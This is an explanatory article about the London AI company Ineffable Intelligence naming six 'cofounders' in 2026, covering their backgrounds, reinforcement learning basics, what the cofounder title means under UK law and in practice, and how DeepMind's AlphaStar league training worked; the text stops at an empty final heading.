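# The six "cofounders" Ineffable Intelligence named in September 2026

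## What was announced, and who the six are

On 7 September 2026 the business magazine Fortune reported that Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, had taken on six people it calls cofounders. The company aims to build superintelligence, meaning AI that would be smarter than any human and possibly smarter than all humans combined. The six are Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki, Lasse Espeholt, Heather Gorham, Alexandre Laterre and Junhyuk Oh. Apps, Czarnecki, Espeholt and Oh are former colleagues of the company's chief executive, David Silver, at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Laterre had been head of research at the AI company InstaDeep, and Gorham had worked for Flying Fish, a venture capital firm.

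All six had recently updated their LinkedIn profiles to show the new jobs, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026). The company confirmed the hires, supplied a group photograph of the six with Silver, and declined to comment further. Much remains unclear, including what shares or pay come with the title and who reports to whom.

Kahn quotes LinkedIn profiles for Espeholt's and Gorham's roles but gives no source for the other four, which may also come from LinkedIn or from someone at the company. People write their own profiles, so a profile is decent evidence of how someone understands their job but weaker evidence of how the company divides authority. Espeholt and Gorham both list "compute", meaning the supply of computing power. Presumably Gorham negotiates for it and Espeholt decides how to use it, but nobody at Ineffable has said so explicitly. The Next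 Web's *Ineffable Intelligence names six cofounders, Fortune reports* repeats Fortune's list of names and roles, so it is not independent confirmation. The company does not appear to have announced any more senior hires by early December 2026.

The hires were news because of Silver. At DeepMind he worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and on AlphaZero, which played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level. He is also a professor at University College London. He left DeepMind in January 2026 after a sabbatical, Kahn (2026) reported at the time in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. A person who knew his plans told Kahn that Silver wanted to return to the "awe and wonder of solving the hardest problems in AI". His company was formed in November 2025 and has no product, but investors valued it at about $5 billion when it raised $1.1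 billion in April 2026.

The press calls companies of this kind "neolabs", meaning AI research companies founded in the past few years to build cutting-edge AI, often by people who left an older laboratory (Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic). Kahn's other examples include Thinking Machines, cofounded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and Safe Superintelligence, cofounded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Several neolabs say they aim to build superintelligence. Ineffable stands out for its commitment to doing so through reinforcement learning, and most of the six have spent years working on that method or the systems around it.

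### The six and their jobs

| Name | Earlier post | Best-known work | Role at Ineffable | Source for the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Apps | Technical program and research delivery lead, Google DeepMind | AlphaStar | Leads "mission acceleration" | Kahn, without a stated source |
| Wojciech Czarnecki | Chief technology officer, Fundamental; before that, researcher at Google DeepMind | AlphaStar; agents that played Capture the Flag in teams | Oversees the science team | Kahn, without a stated source |
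| Lasse Espeholt | Researcher, Google DeepMind | IMPALA, a system for training agents on many machines at once; the MetNet weather models | "Compute, infrastructure, and engineering strategy" | Kahn, from LinkedIn |
| Heather Gorham | Partner, Flying Fish | Flying Fish's early investment in Ineffable | "Compute, fundraising, and operations" | Kahn, from LinkedIn |
| Alexandre Laterre | Head of research, InstaDeep | Jumanji, a collection of simulated problems for training agents | Oversees research engineering | Kahn, without a stated source |
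| Junhyuk Oh | Researcher, Google DeepMind | AlphaStar; DiscoRL, a learning rule that a machine discovered | Runs reinforcement learning | Kahn, without a stated source |

AlphaStar was DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. In 2019 it reached grandmaster level, the game's top league. Silver worked on it with Apps, Czarnecki and Oh. Oh led the reinforcement learning. Czarnecki's field was multi-agent research, the study of how multiple AI systems learn to cooperate or compete. Apps managed large research projects, and before DeepMind he had helped run technology programmes at the bank Barclays and the consultancy Deloitte.

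Based on those three names, The Next Web interprets the hires as an attempt to rebuild a DeepMind team from before the laboratory reorganised around Gemini, Google's commercial AI model. That description fits only those three. Espeholt is known for research done elsewhere at Google. Kahn mentions only Espeholt's weather forecasting, though IMPALA, from 2018, is much closer to Espeholt's current job. Laterre comes from a different company, and Gorham from finance.

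Czarnecki did not come straight from DeepMind either. Eleven days before the announcement, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) described him as "now chief technology officer at Fundamental", a start-up that builds AI models for business data held in tables. The Next Web noticed the mismatch and suggested that either he had moved twice within a year or one of the descriptions was out of date. But he had probably left DeepMind some time before and moved only once in 2026, from Fundamental to Ineffable, because Headline, a venture firm that invested in Fundamental from its first funding round, counts him in the company's technical core "from inception". This is consistent with Kahn's account, which calls the four "former Google DeepMind colleagues" of Silver's and does not say that each resigned from DeepMind to join him. Nolan also lists Espeholt among the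 researchers who had already left DeepMind, without saying where he went.

InstaDeep, Laterre's former employer, started in Tunisia and has its headquarters in London. BioNTech, the German biotechnology company, bought it in 2023. Flying Fish, a small investment firm in Seattle, was the first to invest in Ineffable. It manages less than $250 million, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Gorham first approached Silver on the firm's behalf. GeekWire says she was a principal at the time, while Kahn calls her a partner; a promotion in between would explain the difference. GeekWire also reported in April that she had joined Ineffable's "founding team", so not all of these hires were new in September.

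### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent acts, receives rewards and changes its behaviour to earn more reward. The environment is whatever responds to the agent's actions, such as a game, a simulation or the physical world. The reward is a number, and the people who run the training normally set the rules for it, such as a point for a win or a penalty for a collision.

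Suppose an agent has two actions, left and right. Left always pays 4 points. Right pays 10 points half the time and nothing the other half, so it averages 5 and is the better choice in the long run. The agent starts with no information about any of this. It keeps one number for each action, an estimate of what that action pays, and both estimates begin at 0. After every try it moves the estimate for the action it has just taken halfway towards the reward it received:

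new estimate = old estimate + 0.5 × (reward − old estimate)

Five tries might go like this.

| Try | Action | Reward | Estimate for left | Estimate for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Left | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Right | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Left | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | Right | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | Right | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |

On tries 2 and 4 the agent took the action with the lower estimate. Otherwise it would never have learned that going right can give a reward of 10. After the first try, its estimates were 2 for left and 0 for right. An agent that always chose the higher estimate would have kept going left forever, with its estimate for left rising toward 4 and its estimate for right staying at 0. Researchers call trying lower-estimate actions exploration, and most reinforcement learning methods need some way to make it happen.

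Try 5 shows a different problem. One unlucky result pulled the estimate for right below the estimate for left, even though right is the better action. This agent moves its estimates half of the way towards each reward. If it moved them a tenth of the way, single results would matter less and the estimate for right would, after enough tries, stay much closer to 5, but the agent would learn more slowly. Somebody has to choose that fraction and the formula that uses it. A formula for how an agent changes after experience is called an update rule, and for most of the field's history people have written update rules by hand. In DiscoRL, Oh and his colleagues have a machine search for a better one.

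The agent in the example also has a policy, a rule for choosing its next action from what it observes. Here the policy is to take the action with the higher estimate, except on an occasional turn when it tries the other one. In StarCraft II, the best action depends on where hundreds of units are and on what the opponent is probably doing out of sight. No list of estimates could cover every such situation, so a neural network chooses the action from the observation, and training adjusts the network. Rewards also tend to come late. A Go program may play a couple of hundred moves before it gets a single number for a win or a loss, and the training method then has to determine which moves contributed to the result. Much of the technical work in reinforcement learning goes into that problem.

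### Language models, and what Ineffable wants to build instead

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), which begin training without any rewards. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers feed a neural network enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. The network assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the network to give the actual next word a higher probability. After a very large number of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any text plausibly and has learned a great deal of what people have written down.

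Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, in a stage called post-training. The LLM is now the policy, each word it produces is an action, and a score for the finished answer is the reward. In the version Kahn described in January, people provide the score, and may only give an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down. Developers commonly train a second network to predict those ratings, because it can score far more answers than people could read. They have since added rewards that need no human judge, in which a program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether code passes its tests. This has become a large part of how the leading companies improve their models at mathematics and programming.

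OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use reinforcement learning, but they apply it to pretrained LLMs, while Silver wants Ineffable to do without pretraining. An LLM can already write sentences, follow instructions and attempt a proof before it earns its first reward, whereas an agent without pretraining starts by acting at random. If a task gives a reward only after twenty correct choices in a row, and each choice has two options, an agent that picks at random will succeed about once in a million attempts (2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576), and until it succeeds it has nothing to learn from. An LLM that already makes most of those choices correctly will earn rewards quickly. Silver objects that this head start ties the model to what people already know.

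His company calls the system it hopes to build a superlearner. *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (2026), Google Cloud and Ineffable Intelligence's announcement of their computing deal, defines superlearning as the ability to discover knowledge and skills endlessly "without relying on human data". The system is supposed to start with elementary motor skills and then "rediscover and then transcend" language, science, mathematics and technology. Taken literally, the superlearner would not read any books, and would have to arrive by itself at language or something that serves the same purpose.

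Investors describe it in much the same way, with small differences. Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital, which co-led the April funding round, give the strictest description: "No pre-training. No imitation." In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, they also imagine a machine deriving the laws of physics from first principles. The British government, which has invested through its Sovereign AI Fund, is less strict. In the government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, Josephine Kant, who heads the fund's investments, speaks of a system that discovers "new knowledge from its own experience, rather than ours". A program that found new theorems after starting from human mathematics might fit a loose reading of Kant's description, but it would not fit Sequoia's.

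All of these descriptions come from the company or its investors, and they describe a goal but give little detail about the method. According to GeekWire, Silver told Wired in April that the company would put agents into simulations where they could pursue goals, learn from experience and collaborate with one another. That plan helps explain the hires. The company could clearly use Czarnecki's experience with groups of agents and Laterre's with simulated problems, and it will need someone like Espeholt to keep the training running across thousands of chips.

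It also shows that learning "without human data" still leaves people a lot to do. They have to build the simulations and decide what earns reward inside them, and Huang and Lin write of an agent learning "in a world built to teach it". In Go, the rules define both the world and the reward. Neither the company nor its backers have said in these announcements what the reward would be for language or physics.

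## What "cofounder" means, and whether it fits the six

Ineffable had existed for almost ten months when Fortune reported the hires, and it had already raised $1.1 billion. The Next Web began its own report by complaining that the company had given the title to "six people who did not found it". Whether that is fair depends on what founding a company consists of. People use the word for at least five things:

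- registering the company, a legal act with a date
- owning founder shares, meaning a stake acquired at the start, when shares cost next to nothing
- working on the company before anyone had put money into it
- shaping the plan, meaning what the company will try to do and how
- holding a title that the company grants

In a typical two-person start-up, the same two people do all of these things, so nobody needs to distinguish between them. At Ineffable, different people do them, with almost no overlap.

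### What British company law records

UK law does not define "cofounder". Under the Companies Act 2006, one or more people form a company by putting their names to a short document, the memorandum of association, in which each agrees to take at least one share. The Act calls them subscribers. They send the memorandum to Companies House, the government's company registry, along with the names of the first directors, and the company exists from the date on the registrar's certificate. A subscriber may be the person with the idea, or a friend, a lawyer or an agency that registers companies in bulk.

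Directors manage the company and owe it legal duties. The Act counts anyone who occupies the position of director as one, "by whatever name called", so a cofounder who in practice sat on the board and voted would have a director's duties. Being listed as a "cofounder" on a LinkedIn profile does not give someone a board seat or a vote.

Companies House also lists each "person with significant control", usually someone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, or who can appoint or remove most of the board. The register gives the size of a holding only in bands, and the top band is 75% or more. Someone who owned 20% of a company worth billions would not normally appear on this list.

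The nearest thing to a founder in English law is probably a promoter. Since the nineteenth century, courts have used that word for a person who undertakes to form a company for some project and get it going. Promoters must not make secret profits from the company, but this rule concerns honesty in setting up a business and confers no lasting rank.

Investment contracts often define "founder" by listing names. Those listed typically agree to give up some of their shares if they leave early, and sometimes give investors personal assurances about the business. If Ineffable's investors signed such a contract in April, its list would be good evidence of who counted as a founder then, but neither the company nor its backers have published one.

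### Rose registered the company and Silver took it over

Kahn reported that Companies House records show George "Geordie" Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and investor, set up Ineffable in November 2025. Rose had cofounded the quantum computer maker D-Wave and the robotics company Sanctuary AI. According to AI CERTs, which sells AI certifications, the register showed a single ordinary share. Every subscriber must take at least one share, so a single share at the start implies a single subscriber, presumably Rose.

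Silver became a director on 16 January 2026, after he had left DeepMind. Rose stopped being a person with significant control in February and resigned as a director in July. CorpSignals' *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*, an unofficial summary of the register from around the start of June, lists one controller, a UK resident in the band of 75% or more, who had been entered four months earlier. It also lists two directors, a UK resident appointed four months earlier and a Canadian resident who had been a director from the beginning. It gives no names, but the dates and countries match Silver and Rose. So Silver had almost certainly taken over the company by about February, and none of the six was a director in early June.

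If founding a company meant registering it, Rose would be Ineffable's only founder, but nobody describes the company that way. Rose, a friend of Silver's, probably registered it for him because Silver was on sabbatical from DeepMind in late 2025 and had not formally left. A senior researcher in that position would normally need his employer's permission to run a competing company. Rose's early "significant control" is also less impressive than it sounds, because whoever holds the only share in a new company owns all of it, even if the share cost a penny and the plan was always to hand the company over.

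A spokesperson gave Kahn much the same account, saying that Rose is a friend who helped Silver get the company running and then became an advisor, and that Silver does not consider him a "cofounder". Rose uses the title "founding advisor" on LinkedIn and his own web page, so he and Silver do not seem to disagree about it.

Still, it is odd that the six have the title and Rose does not. He was there first and was a director for about eight months, which may be longer than some of them had worked at Ineffable by September. The difference seems to be that the six have continuing jobs running parts of the company, and that Silver regards them as cofounders. A company can use the word that way, but it then describes someone's present importance more than their part in the company's beginning.

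### When the six joined

The Next Web described the six as people "who arrived this summer". That is probably wrong for four of them.

On 27 April, the day Ineffable announced its $1.1 billion round, the business site Quartz named Czarnecki, Espeholt and Oh as members of Silver's leadership team. The article survives as a copy on another site, QOSHE's *Ex-DeepMind researcher raises $1.1B seed round for London AI startup Ineffable Intelligence* (2026), which credits the names to Bloomberg. The evidence is second-hand, but such a specific claim is hard to explain if none of the three had yet agreed to join. GeekWire reported that Gorham was on the "founding team" by the same week.

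Other accounts from that week also describe an existing team. Knight's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), a Wired profile of Silver, reported that he had recruited leading researchers from DeepMind and other laboratories. The venture firm Lightspeed, which co-led the round with Sequoia, described a group "many of whom have worked with him for years" in its investment announcement, *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026). That would fit the former DeepMind researchers well.

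Neither Quartz nor GeekWire mentioned Apps or Laterre in April. Apps and Laterre may already have been at the company, or they may have arrived in the summer. Apps had worked with Silver at DeepMind, so Lightspeed's description could include him, but that is a guess.

Only Czarnecki's dates openly conflict. In April, Quartz reported that he was at Ineffable, but in late August Nolan still described him as being at Fundamental. Nolan's description was probably out of date. Czarnecki's LinkedIn profile had only recently changed when Fortune reported the hires, so anyone who checked it in August might well have found his old job there. He could also have agreed to join Ineffable in the spring and stayed at Fundamental for several more months, but it would be strange for a start-up's technology chief to keep that job for four months after the press had named him as a leader of another company.

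If this is right, part of September's news was that people who already worked at Ineffable, including Gorham, got new titles. Start-ups often use her earlier label, "founding team", for their first dozen or so employees, whether or not each of them started the company.

A harder test is whether the six joined before the company was funded, and the answer depends on which investment counts. GeekWire put Flying Fish's first cheque about four months before the April round, so around the turn of the year. No public report places any of the six at the company then, and Gorham was presumably still at Flying Fish. Kahn reported at the end of January that Ineffable was still looking for researchers and venture capital.

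Anyone on the leadership team when the April round was announced had very likely agreed to join while the investors were still deciding. Lightspeed wrote that the people around Silver mattered "as much as the research arc behind him". Investors routinely praise a company's team, but Ineffable had no product or revenue for them to judge instead. On that evidence, unlike most employees who join a start-up after its first investment, Czarnecki, Espeholt, Oh and perhaps Gorham helped the company raise its $1.1 billion.

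Who shaped the plan is the hardest thing to establish, because most of the planning would have happened in private conversation. Gorham's contribution is the best documented. Her colleague Frank Chang told GeekWire that he and Gorham talked with Silver about goals, strategy and recruiting while they were still trying to invest. Oh and Silver coauthored the DiscoRL paper, which came out in October 2025, a month before Rose registered the company. That work probably influenced Ineffable's plans, but it doesn't show that Oh helped Silver plan the company.

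### Whom the company and its investors called the founder

Before September, the company's backers and advisers named only one founder, David Silver. The government's investment fund wrote that Silver "founded" the company (Sovereign AI, 2026), as did the law firm that advised Ineffable on its seed financing (Cooley, *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing*, 2026). Index Ventures' announcement, *The Superlearner*, and the one by Huang and Lin at Sequoia name only Silver, although Index also praises his "remarkable team". Lightspeed's undated company profile, *Ineffable Intelligence*, lists only "David Silver - Founder & CEO" under leadership.

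Investors have reasons to put the famous name first, so their pages are weak evidence about who else founded the company. The June press release is better evidence because Ineffable Intelligence issued it jointly with Google Cloud. It calls Ineffable a start-up "founded by AlphaGo visionary David Silver", although at least four of the six were probably working there by then.

Sequoia Capital does use the word "cofounder" elsewhere. Its podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* says that Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, "cofounded" Oak Lab with his former student. This is weak evidence that Ineffable had not given Sequoia a list of cofounders in April. Ineffable might still have had an unannounced, informal understanding with its senior staff.

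The investors disagree about when the company was founded. Lightspeed's profile gives 2025, the year Rose registered it. Sequoia Capital gives 2026, the year Silver joined the board and most of the money arrived. Someone who started work in March 2026 joined four months after the company was registered, but still within the founding year Sequoia gives.

### What the six own

Founders can get rich from their shares. A 1% stake is worth almost nothing on the day a company is registered, but at the April valuation 1% of Ineffable was worth about $51 million. UK employees generally owe income tax when they receive shares for less than their market value, so companies at that stage tend to grant options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price.

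Public records give a rough upper limit on what the six could have owned by June. Cooley describes the $5.1 billion valuation as "post-money", meaning it includes the $1.1 billion the investors put in, so they bought about 21.6% of the company. One person, almost certainly Silver, was registered at 75% or more. Together, these stakes total at least 96.6%, which seems to leave at most 3.4% for everyone else.

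Venture valuations usually count shares that a company has set aside for staff options but not yet issued, while the control register does not. If the investors' $1.1 billion made up a full quarter of the issued shares, all the issued shares were worth $4.4 billion, and options could account for the remaining $700 million of the valuation. The table shows the two extremes.

| Holder | No options set aside | As many options as possible |
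|---|---|---|
| Investors in the April round | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| The registered controller | $3.825 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Everyone else's issued shares | $0.175 billion | None |
| Options set aside for staff | None | $0.7 billion |
| Total | $5.1 billion | $5.1 billion |

The first column assumes the controller has exactly 75% of the whole company, the lowest figure the register allows, and the second assumes he has 75% of the issued shares. Both columns also make three other assumptions, any of which could be wrong: that the investors had received all their shares by June, that the register entry was current, and that the 75% referred to shares and not only to votes.

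The calculation makes it unlikely that Silver and the six had split the company roughly equally, as the founders of a small start-up often do. If the seven had equally divided the part investors didn't own, each would have held about 11% of the company. The six may still have had a lot of money at stake. Even the $175 million in the first column would come to $29 million each if nobody else had any of it, though Rose, early investors and other staff may have shares too.

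CorpSignals lists share issues on 12 March, 7 April and 8 May. The first two came before the funding announcement, so some of those shares could have gone to early colleagues at a low price, or just as easily to investors. The form a company files after issuing shares gives their number, class and price, but not who received them. Shareholders' names appear in a yearly filing called a confirmation statement, and Ineffable's first was due at the beginning of December 2026. Even that would not show any options the six have, or shares someone else holds for them.

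### Tesla, xAI and Thinking Machines

The best-known dispute over the title was at Tesla, the electric-car company. Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning incorporated it in July 2003, and Ian Wright joined them a few months later. Elon Musk led its first large investment round in February 2004 and became chairman. JB Straubel, an engineer, arrived the same year. Eberhard lost his job as chief executive in 2007, and in 2009 he sued Musk, partly over Musk's claim to be a founder. A California judge threw out Eberhard's request for a declaration that Tesla had only two founders. The two sides settled that September on terms that allow all five men to call themselves cofounders.

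So a negotiation decided who had founded Tesla, and the court never had to say what a founder is. Of the five, two had registered the company, Musk had brought most of the early money, and Straubel had joined when the company was already running. Straubel is the most useful comparison for the six, because he shows that a claim that looks weak in a company's first year can look reasonable fifteen years later. He stayed as chief technology officer until 2019 and did a great deal of the work on Tesla's batteries, and few people now object to calling him a cofounder.

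Recent AI companies have tended to start with many cofounders. When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, it presented a founding team of twelve, including Musk. At least six of them had left by February 2026. Kyle Kosic went to OpenAI, and Igor Babuschkin, who had worked on AlphaStar with several of the people now at Ineffable, left to start an investment firm. Murati launched Thinking Machines in February 2025, and the press called at least six people there cofounders. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta that October, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

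xAI lost at least half its founding team in under three years, and Thinking Machines lost about half its cofounders in under one. The title evidently does not stop people from leaving, though it might make them somewhat less likely to leave. To find out, one would have to compare cofounders with equally senior researchers who did not have the title, because AI researchers have been changing jobs so often that the departure rate alone is weak evidence.

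People also keep the title of cofounder after they leave, whereas they give up a title like "head of science". Babuschkin has left xAI but can still call himself a cofounder of it on his CV. This is probably one reason why researchers want the cofounder title.

### Has Ineffable inflated the title?

The case against Ineffable is about incentives. The Next Web makes part of it, saying that a founding credit "costs less than cash" and "recruits the next hire". The full argument is that the title costs a company little cash and carries status that attracts more good people, but is worth less the more widely companies hand it out. If this is right, each company has a reason to use the word generously, and outsiders eventually learn very little from it.

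Giving someone the cofounder title takes no cash, but it has other drawbacks. If shares come with it, someone else owns less of the company. At Ineffable, much of that reduction would come from Silver. Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) reports that he has pledged to give away everything he makes from his stake, so giving shares to a colleague would leave him less to give to charity. The title also poses some risk to the company's reputation. When Zoph left Thinking Machines, the news was that a cofounder had gone, which sounds much worse than the loss of a research manager.

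The title may have given the six more status. Fortune ran an exclusive about them changing their LinkedIn profiles. It might have run the story anyway because of Silver's reputation and the size of the funding round, but "six cofounders" makes a better headline than "six department heads". But the magazine put "cofounders" in quotation marks, so at least one experienced reporter was already skeptical of the title.

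The title could attract the next hire or deter them. A researcher considering the company might hope to become the eighth cofounder, or might see that seven people already have the title and conclude that the important jobs are taken.

The premise about lost value is the most convincing. A hundred start-ups with two cofounders each have 200 cofounders in total. If one start-up names seven instead, there are 205, and the word means about what it did before. If all hundred name seven, there are 700, and an investor who meets one learns much less from the title about what that person did. A company that does this early gets the whole benefit and bears almost none of the loss in value. This is a reason to worry about the practice across the industry, but it can't show that any one of the six has an undeserved title. That would require knowing what that person did and when.

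The best defence of Ineffable's use of "cofounder" is that people who joined early took a real risk. In April, according to Quartz, the company had no product, no revenue and no published roadmap. Anyone who left a good job to join before the round closed was betting on Silver and a research idea that most of the industry was not pursuing. That probably applies to Czarnecki, Espeholt and Oh, and perhaps to Gorham. The defence is much weaker for anyone who joined after April, when the company had $1.1 billion and salaries were presumably safe for years. Later recruits could still be giving up a lot, such as stock in a company with a surer future, but almost every senior person who changes jobs does the same.

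Large equity stakes would be a good reason to call the six cofounders, but nobody outside the company can currently check whether they have them. The remaining argument is that they share responsibility for the science, the reinforcement learning, the engineering, the computing power and much of the day-to-day running of the company. The laboratory has not yet decided what its first big experiments will be, so the people in those jobs will decide much of what the company becomes. That seems a decent reason to call them something grander than employees, but "founding team", the phrase on Gorham's profile in April, would have been enough.

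"Cofounder" implies more than that, and the title is hard to reconcile with Ineffable's June press release. The four who were probably there by April have a reasonable case for the title in its looser, modern sense. The case for Apps and Laterre rests on their present jobs until someone establishes when they started. None of the six has a public claim to have started the company as Silver did, and in June the register listed none of them as a director, so none had a director's formal authority. Board seats would support the company's case more than the title does.

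## Learning against and alongside other agents: AlphaStar and Capture the Flag

Silver worked with Apps, Czarnecki and Oh on AlphaStar, and with Czarnecki on DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents. In both projects the agents learned mainly by playing other agents that were learning too. The opponents improve as the agent does, so nobody has to find ones of the right strength. But this kind of training can go wrong in a way that practice on a fixed task can't.

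### Why self-play can go in circles

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. IBM researchers used it in 1992 for TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, and AlphaZero later learned the same way.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) uses rock-paper-scissors to show how training an agent against its own latest version can fail. Suppose an agent usually plays rock. The next version learns to beat it with paper, the one after that learns to play scissors, and the one after that learns to play rock again. The fourth version plays just like the first, and the scissors version loses to rock, which the paper version could beat. A chart of wins against the latest opponent would still show constant progress, because each version beats the one before it.

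One remedy, fictitious self-play, trains the agent against a random mixture of all its past versions. In two-player games where one side's win is the other's loss, this mixture approaches an equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time, and an agent facing that mixture gains nothing by favoring any option.

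StarCraft II has similar cycles. Flying units can destroy ground units that can't shoot upwards, anti-aircraft units can beat those flying units, and the original ground units may well beat the anti-aircraft units. DeepMind tried fictitious self-play on the game and found that it did not produce strong agents. Part of the problem is that an agent whose opponents are drawn evenly from past versions wastes many games on those it already beats almost every time.

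### AlphaStar started by imitating people

A game of StarCraft II lasts about ten minutes. An agent takes thousands of actions, with around 10^26 possible choices at each step, and learns only at the end whether it has won. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to win with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will handle them badly and lose, so training will push it back towards ground units. To discover that aircraft can win, it would have to stumble on thousands of sensible steps in a row.

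The team began with 971,000 replays, which are recordings of every action in a match, from human players in the top 22%. At each moment in a replay, the network received what the player had seen so far and predicted what the player did next. The team then trained the network further on 16,000 games that very strong players had won. Before any reinforcement learning, the agents ranked above 84% of human players.

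Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. To keep the agents close to human play, the team penalised them when their choices diverged from the imitation agent's. In some games, the team also gave the main agents extra reward for following a strategy from a human replay, such as the order in which the player built the first 20 buildings and units.

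To measure how much this helped, the team ran smaller experiments on one map with one of the game's three races. They rated the agents on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's "very easy" computer opponent scores 418.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
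| The same, plus the penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus strategies from human replays | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent played worse than the "very easy" opponent. That is awkward for a company that plans to do without human data, but these runs were short. Each stopped at 10 billion steps, probably a tenth or less of what a main agent got in the full training, and an agent starting from nothing would need the extra time most. The experiment therefore shows how much human games speed up learning, but not whether an agent could eventually manage without them.

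### The league

After imitation training, the team put 12 agents, four for each race, into a "league". The system regularly saved frozen copies of the agents as permanent opponents, and after 44 days the league had almost 900 players.

Only the three main agents, one per race, were meant to become good all-round players. Three main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents. An exploiter might find one early attack that the main agent couldn't handle and do little else well, but it would still be useful because the main agent would then have to learn to stop that attack. Six league exploiters looked for strategies that could beat everyone in the league. When a main exploiter succeeded, or had trained long enough without succeeding, the system saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation agent so that it would look for a different weakness. The system reset league exploiters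 only a quarter of the time.

The main agents played about a third of their games against the latest versions of one another and themselves. For most of the others, the system chose past players by a rule that favoured those the agent lost to. Each possible opponent gets a weight:

weight = (1 − the agent's win rate against that opponent)^p

The chance of drawing an opponent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Vinyals and colleagues do not give a value for the exponent p in their formula. The *starcraft player* in DI-engine, an open-source library with its own version of the league, uses 2. With p = 2 and three possible opponents, the rule gives the following results.

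| Opponent | Agent's win rate | Weight | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 1% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 23% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 76% |

The weights add up to 1.07, so the agent will meet C in 0.81 ÷ 1.07, or about three-quarters, of these games. If it improves until it wins half its games against C, the chances become 2% for A and 49% each for B and C. If it later starts losing to A, A's weight rises and the agent plays A more often.

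A drawback of this rule is that an agent learns very little from playing an opponent it cannot beat. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the team instead weighted each opponent by the win rate multiplied by (1 − the win rate). With the same three opponents, this gives 21%, 58% and 21%, so the agent mostly plays an opponent about as good as itself.

The smaller experiments suggest that the league did what the team wanted. Plain self-play produced an agent rated 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 reached by mixing self-play with the weighting rule. But the self-play agent had forgotten a lot as it became strong. Against whichever of its own past versions it did worst against, it won only 46% of games on average, compared with 71% for the mixture. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

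The team also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in the finished league, meaning groups of three players in which each beats the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million cycles included an exploiter, while only around 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Part of that gap arose because exploiters outnumbered main agents. Still, the main agents seem to have improved over time with very little cycling.

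### Could AlphaStar beat the world's best players?

In 2019 DeepMind had AlphaStar play anonymously on Battle.net, the game's public matchmaking system. The final agents played 30 games with each race. Their ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, which put AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players.

The team limited AlphaStar's speed and view. An agent could take at most 22 actions in five seconds and, like a human player, had to move a camera around the map to see an area in full. It also reacted with a delay of about a tenth of a second and decided in advance when to look next, on average about 0.4 seconds later. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who advised DeepMind and co-wrote the paper, thought these conditions were fair. AlphaStar kept a few advantages, such as the ability to select its units anywhere on the map.

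Kahn wrote in September that AlphaStar "could beat the world's best human players". The best support for this is an earlier version's 5–0 wins over two professionals, Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, in December 2018. But Wünsch was not playing his usual race, as AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out. That version also had looser limits on its speed, did not have to move a camera, and played only one race on one map. Komincz won a later game against a prototype that used a camera.

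The ladder results suggest the opposite. About 90,000 players had a rank on the European server, so "above 99.8%" means up to 180 people there could have been at or above AlphaStar's level. Wünsch was one of them. To check their method of calculating ratings, Vinyals and colleagues applied it to his last 200 matches and got 6,334, higher than AlphaStar's rating with its best race. Under the rating formula they used, AlphaStar's Protoss agent would have won about 46% of its games against him.

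Ladder games also don't test how an agent performs against a good player who faces it repeatedly and looks for its weaknesses. Dave Churchill, who studies StarCraft AI at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Garisto (2019) that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before and was "not yet even close" to world-champion level. Irpan (2019), in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, put the chance that AlphaStar could beat any professional in a best-of-five series by February 2020 at about 45%, down from 55%.

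Kahn's phrase is therefore too strong. AlphaStar could win games against top professionals, and an early version won whole matches under easier conditions, but the final version's published rating was lower than those of some top professionals.

### Capture the Flag

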